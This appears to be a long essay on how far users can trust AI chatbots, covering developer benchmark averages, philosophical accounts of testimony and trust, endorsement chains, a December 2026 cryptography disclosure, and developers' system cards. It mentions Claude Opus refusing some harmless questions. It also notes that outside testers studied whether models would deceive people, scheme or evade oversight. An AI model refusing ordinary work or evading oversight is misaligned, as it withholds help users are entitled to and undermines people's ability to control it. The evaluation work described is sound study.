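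The subject matters as well. Artificial Analysis reports that in the original results, models from three different developers led across the six domains, and the paper recommended choosing a model for the task instead of for its general performance. Other kinds of task can give very different figures. The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Retelling the news is a different task from recalling a fact, and neither figure measures how often an assistant is right about two medicines.

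An answer may not come from the model version the user chose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some questions, and an optional setting passed those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the older model's help, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Such handovers are usually rare. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw them on 2% of tasks in a test of professional work, and reports Anthropic's statement that they happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But they were common in the subjects that Fable 5 tended to refuse, so a user who asked about one of those subjects might have been reading Opus 4.8's answer.

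### Developers' averages and the spread within each developer

A more recent table allows a direct comparison of developers with their own models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered without web search or other tools. The researchers' main results give the percentage of questions that each model got right on a single try, with the model doing as much reasoning as its settings in the test allowed. The averages for the three developers are:

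- OpenAI: (97.8 + 97.3 + 96.8 + 96.1 + 94.7 + 74.8) / 6 = 92.9%
- Google: (96.8 + 95.6 + 94.1 + 92.5 + 87.1 + 83.8 + 68.7) / 7 = 88.4%
- Anthropic: (93.4 + 91.7 + 91.2 + 85.7 + 83.6) / 5 = 89.1%

| Developer | Average | Best model | Worst model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 92.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.8% | GPT-6 Luna, 74.8% | 23.0 points |
| Google | 88.4% | Gemini 4 Neon, 96.8% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 68.7% | 28.1 points |
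| Anthropic | 89.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, 93.4% | Claude Haiku 5.5, 83.6% | 9.8 points |

The highest and lowest developer averages are 4.5 points apart, while the spread among a single developer's models is between 9.8 and 28.1 points. GPT-6 Luna does worse than every Google model in the table except Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although a user who knew only the developers would expect an OpenAI model to do slightly better than a Google one.

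Much of the spread comes from small, fast models, however, and the averages depend on how many of those the researchers included. Without the five smallest models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's three Flash models), the averages become 96.5% for OpenAI, 94.8% for Google and 90.5% for Anthropic. The gap between the highest and lowest averages grows to 6.0 points, and the spreads within each developer's models fall to 3.1, 4.3 and 7.7 points. So the developer's name is more informative to someone who knows she is using one of its larger models. The developer accounts for about 6.5% of the variation in scores across all 18 models, but about 63% across the 13 larger ones.

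That second figure is based on few models, and one of them affects it heavily. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 93.4%. Leaving out the older version too raises Anthropic's average to 92.1% and shrinks the gap between the developers to 4.4 points. A developer's average changes with each release, and a user of the new version gains nothing by averaging its score with the old one's.

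She also can't assume that a company's most expensive model is its most accurate. Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google positions above it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Opus 5.5, partly because Opus refused some harmless questions. Accuracy also depends on a model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7% right at its highest level of reasoning and 79.3% at a low one.

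The form of the question can matter more than any of this. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers calculated that Gemini 4 Hydrogen would answer a whole group of similar questions correctly on every try 93.3% of the time for mathematics and rule-following, but only 47.9% of the time for images. Most leading models do well on questions like the user's if she types the names of her two medicines. If she photographs the boxes instead, the model must first read the labels, and reading text in images was among the tasks models did worst.

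Some features of the test limit what it shows about developers. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the scores are weak evidence of everyday accuracy. The researchers work at Google, and a Google model graded the answers, though OpenAI's models took the top two places. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers graded as wrong, it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right. Individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time on the final set of original questions, before the researchers wrote variants. That is below the leading models' scores on the whole test.

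### What a user can judge without test results

Most users will never look at such tables. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that none of the five ways people ordinarily decide whether to believe something they read online works for chatbots. His examples come from the chatbots of 2023, and some of his argument no longer applies to later models.

One way to decide whether to rely on a source is to ask whether it is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world they talk about, and so has no concern for truth. He gives the example of two lawyers a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that it found the cases in legal databases, although it couldn't search any.

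Many assistants can now search the web and cite what they find, as Copilot did in the Thai test, so a user can ask whether the cited page is authoritative. Magnus also predicted that a system trained on talk about chess would sometimes make illegal moves, and that any chatbot would inevitably go wrong in some conversations. The general prediction still holds, but models are now far better at tasks with strict rules than his examples suggest. Kelly and colleagues, for example, cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A source can earn authority through a record of being right, whether or not it cares about truth.

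Readers also judge a text by its style, because people who write like physicists usually know some physics. Chatbots can write like an expert on any subject, so their style doesn't show what they know. This argument has become stronger as models have improved, because better models state their mistakes as confidently as their correct answers.

A third way is to ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus thinks this only helps readers reject absurd claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who doesn't know the thesis can see that two of those names must be wrong. But he argues that a plausible answer gives no reason for belief, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish a guess from an assertion.

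On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now seldom give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one, but Claude Fable 5.2 still does so more than half the time. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. This difference could be one of the more useful things to infer from a developer's name. But the researchers didn't record how often each company's models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether an expression of doubt is a sign of error.

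The fourth way, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it passes, believe it about the rest. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out just where the questioner's does. It failed with ChatGPT, which could explain the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in philosophy of science, but gave terrible answers about a closely related thesis. A user who knew only the well-known topic would have judged ChatGPT reliable and believed its answers about the thesis.

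Newer evidence mostly supports him. Across the subjects in Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do worst on the kinds of question that people found easiest. Getting a question wrong also only weakly predicted whether a model would get a close variant wrong. Greater accuracy also makes calibration harder. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all ten of ten spot checks, while one that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. Ten correct answers are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely from the better model, although the weaker one makes five times as many mistakes.

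Finally, people consult several sources and believe what those sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and he is partly right. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries. Asking again can expose only the second kind of error. A rival developer's assistant isn't a fully independent check either, because models from different companies often failed the same question. In one group of four similar questions about space, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong at least once, but they made very few errors on the other three.

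All five arguments rest on Magnus's point that developers retrain and adjust their chatbots between one conversation and the next. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have mocked in public, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer. Accuracy also varies with the topic and the wording, so Magnus concludes that it would make no sense to state a chatbot's accuracy as a single percentage. He is right about a percentage meant to cover everything a chatbot produces, and one meant to cover everything a company makes would make even less sense. But testers now publish separate figures for particular versions, settings and subjects, and his objections show what each figure has to specify.

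He ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. A recent score for this version on drug interactions would be such a reason. "It's made by a good company" is also clear, but it explains much less about why to trust the chatbot.

### Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that a good score is not enough to make generative AI worthy of trust. He grants that it is reliable, in the sense that it gives accurate results with a high probability, but holds that trust also requires safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. Nobody should trust a parachute with a flaw that brings it close to jamming on every jump, even if it opens 99% of the time.

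Pritchard uses a lottery ticket to make the same point about belief. Someone who concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost is almost certain to be right. But she doesn't know that it has lost, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

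He thinks beliefs based on AI answers are like the first person's. When a model invents a source and then withdraws it as soon as the user objects, he takes this to show that the model is indifferent to truth, rather than confused or deceitful. Training makes it imitate what knowledgeable people would say, so it is usually right, but it can easily produce falsehoods, including where no human expert would go wrong.

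This argument already allows for a low error rate, so finding one can't refute it. Testing it requires evidence about near misses, meaning cases where the model was right but would have gone wrong if the user had asked again or changed a detail. Humanity's First Exam comes close to measuring these. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times and worked out how often it would be right four times out of four. They had also written the questions in groups of four that differed in details such as names or layout but required the same skill. For each group, they worked out how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four for each question.

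| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first two figures are almost the same. It got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time, so repeating a question rarely changed the result. If each try had carried an independent 2.2% risk of error, the model would have got all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. The model is more like a footbridge with a few rotten planks that the walker can't see than like Pritchard's parachute, which nearly jams on every jump.

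GPT-6 Luna fits Pritchard's description much better. It was right on three-quarters of single tries, but it was right on all 16 tries in only about a quarter of the groups. OpenAI developed both models, so neither the company's name nor the label "generative AI" is enough to tell whether an answer is safe in his sense. Pritchard's argument also has a reference class problem, because he draws one conclusion about a very broad class of systems.

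He could reply that even the best model got at least one question wrong in about 8% of the groups, so a small change to a question sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Whether this matters to the user depends on how similar another question must be before an error on it counts against her belief about this one, which is again a matter of choosing a class. Either way, the test doesn't show how safe her answer is. Its questions were chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, which probably makes the models look more fragile than they are in everyday use. But drug interactions may be harder than counting mugs, and the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience was wrong in about 13% of the answers it gave.

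Pritchard's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He says that people can't gain knowledge by trusting generative AI alone, but allows that they can by checking its answers against independent evidence. And a belief can be justified without being knowledge. The ticket holder has excellent grounds for thinking she has probably lost. Similarly, the user could be justified in thinking her answer is probably right, which is all her reasoning was meant to establish, even if Pritchard is correct that she doesn't know it is right.

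### What the name adds to the model, version and subject

Suppose the user learns which version and setting her assistant uses, and that independent testers asked it 1,000 questions about drug interactions, of which it got 950 right. She then learns who developed it. In the earlier example, a good reputation raised the accuracy she should expect by 3.3 points, but only by making it more likely that she had one of the better models. Now that she has a test result for this version on questions like hers, the developer's reputation should barely change her estimate of how often it gets them right.

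The developer's reputation could still help her judge things the test left out. The developer may have changed the model since it was tested, or may pass some questions to another model. If the company has a record of announcing such changes, she has more reason to think the score still applies. If the score comes from the developer itself, she is also relying directly on its honesty. And if the company is known to have specialists look for unusual cases, such as a rare kidney disease, its reputation may be some evidence about cases the testers didn't include. In each of these situations, a specific fact about how the company behaves helps her much more than a general good opinion of it.

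Users seldom have such a score, though. AA-Omniscience covers health as a whole, and Humanity's First Exam doesn't test medical knowledge at all. Someone who knows the version but has no result for her subject has to estimate its accuracy from a broader class, such as the developer's other models. Those models are most useful just after a release, before anyone outside the company has tested the new version, but even then the previous version can be only a rough guide. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 1 point higher than GPT-6 Astra on single tries in Humanity's First Exam, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.7 points higher than Fable 5.1. A user who assumed that Fable 5.2 would match Fable 5.1 would have been off by more than the gap between any two of the developers' averages.

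## How warrant passes from one endorser to the next

Users usually learn of a developer's reputation secondhand. Suppose the user in the medicine case thinks well of the developer because her sister does. Her sister heard from a colleague that the developer's assistant was the best for health questions, and the colleague had read this in a magazine review. The reviewer, the colleague and the sister are all endorsers, people who vouch for a developer or its model. If the reviewer tested the assistant carefully, the user may have a good reason to believe its answers even though she has never heard of the review.

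### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed countless things without evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought such beliefs could be rational, because someone who has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reason to believe it, even if she couldn't follow the expert's reasoning. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

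Hardwig also held that this kind of dependence gives the believer no evidence for the claim itself, and he later called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind". Goldman objects that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons can still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, also rejects the no-evidence claim, because it has paradoxical results. Experts rely on other experts for much of what they believe, so if an expert got no evidence from her colleagues' reports, she would often lack the reasons that a layperson credits her with.

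The user's sister has reasons to trust the colleague, who has reasons to trust the magazine. The user has reasons to trust only her sister, and doesn't know about the colleague or the magazine. Her belief is well founded only if her sister is good at choosing whom to believe about AI models, and someone can be honest and sensible without being good at that.

### Whether the speaker has to know

Many philosophers think that testimony transmits warrant from speaker to hearer. On this view, a speaker can't pass on more warrant than she has, and the first speaker in a chain must have got hers from something other than testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that testimony depends on other sources of warrant, such as perception and memory, which don't depend on testimony.

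According to Goldman, Tyler Burge holds a view of this kind. A hearer's justification depends partly on whether the speaker's own belief is justified, although Burge also recognises a "proprietary" justification that belongs to the hearer alone. Robert Audi holds in *The Place of Testimony in the Fabric of Knowledge and Justification* (1997) that a hearer can't come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it, but can be justified in believing it even if the speaker wasn't. If the reviewer only reworded a press release, on Audi's view the user doesn't know that the assistant is good at health questions, but she could still be justified in believing it.

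Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) contains the best-known counterexamples to the transmission view. Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher, believes in creationism but thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to come to know this, although Stella doesn't believe it. In another case, a surgeon falsely tells a woman that her eyesight is malfunctioning. She ignores him and reports, correctly, that she has seen a badger. His warning is a defeater she can't answer, so she doesn't know what she saw, but a friend who never heard the warning can learn it from her.

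A defender of transmission can reply that Stella merely relays what scientists know. Peter Graham blocks this reply with a version in which a creationist teacher finds a fossil himself, works out what it shows and teaches that conclusion without believing it. His pupils then learn something that nobody knew before.

Lackey also argues that a knowledgeable speaker isn't enough for a listener to gain knowledge. A man who would believe anything his neighbour told him doesn't gain knowledge from her, even when she has it. The same goes for an admirer of a company who would repeat any praise of it.

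Lackey concludes that hearers learn from what speakers say, and that a speaker's statements can be reliable even if her beliefs aren't. This fits the medicine case well, since a magazine's reviewer might distrust all AI models and still report accurately which one did best. But the thesis *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* argues that neither reliability nor the hearer's own inference from the fact that someone said something can fully explain testimony. It holds that a complete account also needs the idea that a speaker's justification can come to support the hearer's belief.

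Peet and Pitcovski argue in *Lost in Transmission* that transmission also conflicts with the idea that a person's epistemic state, together with her practical circumstances, determines what she can rationally do. Suppose the reviewer spent a month testing the assistant on drug interactions and would now reasonably take its word about his own tablets. If his justification reached the user intact, she could reasonably take its word about hers without checking. Yet it seems sensible for her to be more careful than he is, because she has only heard that the assistant is good.

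Both sides could agree that the praise reaching the user is worth something only if she would probably have heard less of it had the assistant done badly in the reviewer's test, whatever the people who passed it along believe. This matters more to her than the dispute does.

### When nobody has tested the model

Sanford Goldberg, in *Reductionism and the Distinctiveness of Testimonial Knowledge* (2006), and Benjamin McMyler, in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011), argue that people who learn something from testimony may refer challenges to the person who told them. If a friend asks the user how she knows that the assistant is good, she can give what reasons she has and then refer the friend to her sister, who told her so. Someone who concludes from a restaurant's empty tables that the food is bad has to defend that conclusion herself.

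The friend could in principle trace the recommendation back through the sister and the colleague to the reviewer, who could produce the questions and the scores. But people often forget where they heard something. The sister may say only that everyone recommends the company, which leaves the friend with nobody to ask.

A reviewer may praise an assistant because it is popular, when it is popular largely because of favourable reviews. If reviewers would have praised it just as readily had it been inaccurate, their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of accuracy. This remains true however many honest and careful people repeat the praise.

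The user can't tell from the praise whether anyone tested the assistant. Internalists and externalists could disagree about whether she is justified, as they could about Alec and his guru. But once she learns that nobody tested it, she has a defeater, and they should agree that the endorsement no longer supports her belief.

A chain that starts with a press release is a little better, since the company may have tested its model. But then the user is relying on the company's account of itself while thinking she is relying on a magazine. Her sister may also have some evidence of her own from asking the assistant about subjects she knows well.

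### What a verdict loses on the way

Even a chain that starts with a real test usually loses strength. Suppose the reviewer praises 80% of reliable developers and 40% of less reliable ones, so that his praise has the same likelihood ratio, 2, as a good reputation had in the earlier example. Let each person who passes the verdict on reverse it one time in ten, perhaps by confusing two companies. If *p* is the chance that one person hears a favourable verdict, the chance that the next person does is

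0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

After one person has passed a verdict on, the chance that it is favourable falls from 80% to 74% for reliable developers and rises from 40% to 42% for less reliable ones, so the ratio is 0.74 / 0.42, or 1.76. The table continues the calculation, again starting from even odds that the developer is reliable. Its last column covers a stricter review that praises 80% of reliable developers but only 5% of less reliable ones.

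| People who have passed the verdict on | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer is reliable | Expected accuracy | Likelihood ratio from the stricter review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 67% | 88.3% | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 64% | 87.8% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 61% | 87.3% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 59% | 86.9% | 2.4 |

The weak verdict's ratio was already low and could not fall far, but the strong verdict's ratio falls by two-thirds at the first step. After three people have passed the strong verdict on, its ratio is only slightly higher than the weak verdict's was at the start. Someone who reverses one verdict in ten reports favourably on at least 10% of bad developers and at most 90% of good ones, so a verdict she passes on can never have a ratio above 9. The better the original test, the more a user therefore gains by reading the result herself.

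People who pass on a verdict probably exaggerate it more often than they reverse it. "It came second in a test of general knowledge" can become "it's very good on facts" and then "you can trust it about medicines". Each speaker may think she is repeating what she heard, but by the end the endorsement covers questions on which nobody tested the model.

### Why trust doesn't simply carry over

Being taller is a transitive relation, because if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. The computer security researchers Bruce Christianson and William Harbison argue in *Why Isn't Trust Transitive?* (1996) that trust isn't transitive. If it were, Beth could add to the things Ann trusts without Ann's consent or knowledge. The user never decided to trust the magazine, and might have refused if asked.

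People also usually trust someone for a particular purpose. A woman may trust her sister to look after her children but not to choose a babysitter. Audun Jøsang, who developed a system of reasoning called subjective logic, therefore distinguishes trusting a source to do something from trusting it to recommend others who can. For the user's chain to work, she must trust her sister as a judge of recommendations, the sister must trust the colleague in the same way, and the reviewer must have judged the assistant on drug interactions.

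If these conditions hold, some trust can pass along the chain, though with less force. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001) includes a rule for this. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. If the user's opinion of her sister as a recommender is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and her sister's opinion of the assistant is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the user's opinion of the assistant should be

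b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂.

Suppose the user's opinion of her sister is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and her sister's opinion of the assistant is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The user's belief in the assistant is then 0.72, her disbelief 0.04 and her uncertainty 0.24. If the sister is instead passing on the opinion of a colleague, whom she trusts as much as the user trusts her, the user's belief falls to 0.58 and her uncertainty rises to 0.39.

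Under Jøsang's rule, doubts about the sister leave the user uncertain about the assistant rather than leading the user to distrust it. Under the likelihood calculation, if the sister reversed every verdict, her praise would be excellent evidence against the assistant, because the user could believe the opposite of what she said. Jøsang's rule is more realistic for most endorsers, because careless people are rarely wrong so consistently.

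### When several endorsements count as one

The user may also hear the same praise from several people. If two endorsers each have a ratio of 2 and judged the developer independently, she can multiply the ratios. Even odds that the developer is reliable then become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and the expected accuracy is 91.0%. If both endorsers copied one review, the odds are 2 to 1 and the expected accuracy is 88.3%, the same as if she had heard from one person.

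Goldman shows why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X be the guru's belief in some claim H, and Y a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and his agreement adds no evidence for H, even though he is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true if he adopts only 80% of the guru's beliefs but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones, because the second bracket is then 0.8 / 0.8. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

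An extra endorser adds support only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. According to Goldman, this can happen if she reached her view independently of the first endorser, as a second eyewitness would, or if she heard the first endorser's reasons and looked for flaws in them. He therefore thinks a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would not have to side with the creationists.

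The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts to be independent until they learn otherwise, and so may treat the number who agree as evidence. Goldman answers that people in one field very often share influences, and that novices can be expected to know this. His answer applies even more strongly to praise of AI developers. Reviewers read the same published test scores and attend the same product launches, so five favourable reviews may all be based on one set of scores.

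Other replies defend the followers. David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), argues that a follower's agreement can count as evidence if he is good at choosing whom to follow. Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argues that someone can depend on a source while watching for signs that it has gone wrong. Both replies show that dependence needn't be blind copying, but Goldman's formula can accommodate them. Suppose a second magazine examines how the first one ran its test before repeating the verdict. If it repeats 90% of the praise for reliable developers and 60% of the praise for less reliable ones, it raises the combined ratio from 2 to 3.

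Copying can also arise among people who all reason well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explain how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose people choose in turn between two assistants, A and B, one of which is better. Each person has tried both and formed an impression that has a two-in-three chance of being right. Each sees earlier people's choices but not their impressions, and follows her own impression if the evidence is otherwise balanced.

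The first two people's choices reveal their impressions. If both choose A, the odds that A is better are 4 to 1. A third person whose own impression favours B would lower them only to 2 to 1, so she chooses A anyway. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade, and in this example it begins as soon as either assistant leads by two. The group settles on the worse assistant 20% of the time, however many people join. If 101 people instead pooled their impressions and chose by majority, they would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

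Everyone in the cascade is still being sensible, since a person who relied on her own impression would be wrong 33% of the time. But an outsider who sees a million people using A has no better evidence than the first two choices provided. Cascades are also fragile, because a single good test can outweigh the little evidence they rest on. Real users tell each other about their experiences, which makes a cascade less likely, but they seldom find out whether an answer about drug interactions was right.

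### A discovery that almost nobody could check

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public had to decide what to believe about a discovery that very few people had seen.

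The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects secret networks, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US bodies cited the companies' discoveries in a joint statement but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, backed the NSA's call.

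The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

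By then, thirteen organisations had backed the warning: eight companies, three US bodies, the NCSC and the prime minister's office. If their endorsements were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise even odds to 8,192 to 1. If they were all repeating a single disclosure, the odds would be 2 to 1. Neither figure is right, because the first disclosure was much stronger evidence than a magazine's praise, and some of the later endorsers probably checked it.

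The chain begins with researchers at the two companies, who had seen the results. If the companies worked separately, they are independent witnesses. The public has only their word for that, but rivals have little reason to credit each other with a discovery that one of them didn't make. The NSA learned of the weaknesses from the companies, but it probably added evidence of Goldman's second kind, because it has the mathematicians to check such a claim and would have had good reason to do so before telling operators to make expensive changes. Whitehouse's word "valid" could mean that the NCSC had checked the result, or that it accepted what the Americans had told it. If it only accepted their account, it added little evidence, and the prime minister's office added even less.

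Some evidence came from what people did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance also accepted a widely available combination of old and new encryption that the agency had previously recommended against. Neither step would make much sense if the discovery were just publicity, although the announcement does advertise how capable the companies' models are.

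A sceptic could not trace the chain back far. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why its details were secret, were "for NSA". The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. A sceptic's questions may well have good answers, but the public can't obtain them.

In July, by contrast, outsiders could examine Anthropic's results without relying on anyone's endorsement. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks, one that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was harder to check.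 Even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

Experts' silence was also less informative in December than it would normally be. If a company published its methods, experts would soon object to a false result, so a lack of objections would support the result. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that academic cryptographers were largely quiet about the undisclosed findings. Those who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, so they would have been quiet whether or not they had doubts.

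An endorsement can seem to cover more than it does. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the government's standards agency, stated that it had assessed recent results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian concludes that NIST was apparently referring to a theoretical attack Anthropic had published on 30 November against the mathematics behind those standards. A hurried reader might instead think that NIST had examined the secret discovery.

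### What the public could justifiably believe

A member of the public could justifiably believe that the companies had found a real weakness in some cryptography now in use. People with the skill to recognise it had seen it, at least one capable agency had probably checked it, and several organisations were paying to act on it. If the claim were false, the companies would also be deceiving a government able to detect the deception.

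The reassurance that there was no immediate threat was probably true, but it had weaker support than the discovery, and a careful reader would be less confident of it. The US agencies described it as an assessment made "in consultation with these technology companies", so their agreement with the companies came from a shared judgement. Both also wanted to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort after a week of confusing warnings. The companies also noted that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and they can't be sure what others have found.

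People could say the least about which algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of encryption on the web (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

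Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, based his argument on the NSA's published guidance, which told operators to look for several algorithms, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. He inferred that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might serve as a stopgap. Readers could check this argument against the guidance, which gave it an advantage over Prince's briefing, but it depended on the NSA having chosen its words carefully.

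Bruce Schneier then added to a 3 December post that a reliable source had told him one of those curves, P-256, was broken. Valsorda had published his inference the day before, and readers couldn't tell whether Schneier's source had seen the discovery or had been persuaded by Valsorda's post. They could reasonably suspect P-256, but they shouldn't have counted the two reports as fully independent.

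The answer made little difference to most people. Whitehouse said that anyone using reputable services and devices that update automatically would get the better encryption without doing anything. The user with the bad back could accept all this and think better of both companies. She would have good evidence that their unreleased models were strong at mathematics, but hardly any about whether the released model she uses is right about painkillers.

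## What outside evaluators and certificates can vouch for

An endorsement of an AI model supports only the claim that the endorser investigated, and only if the endorser had enough access to find problems and enough freedom to report them. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report on its own tests. Members of the public vote on the model's answers, nonprofits grade the company, and outside researchers may examine how it trained the model. A user may hear all of this as "the experts rate it highly", even though each source assesses something different.

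### Developers' reports on their own models

Developers call these reports system cards or model cards. The developer chooses the tests, runs them with full access, pays for them and decides what to publish. A system card is therefore the company's own account, and its reliability depends on the company's honesty and skill at testing.

A developer's own report can still contain evidence that nobody else could collect. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models on questions like those people ask ChatGPT, and had another model check the factual claims in the answers. It found at least one major error in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 22% for an earlier model, o3. Outsiders don't have the conversations needed to run this test. The result comes close to what the user with the bad back wants to know, although it covers all subjects together and OpenAI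 has since replaced GPT-5.

Developers mostly commission outside tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test whether it could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments or attack computer systems, and whether it would deceive people or evade their oversight. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against the people in charge of them, contributed to the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects it assessed.

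A developer can also leave a misleading impression without saying anything false. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company could describe its model's error rate in the same flattering way, and only someone who had seen the private figures would notice.

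### Rankings by popular vote

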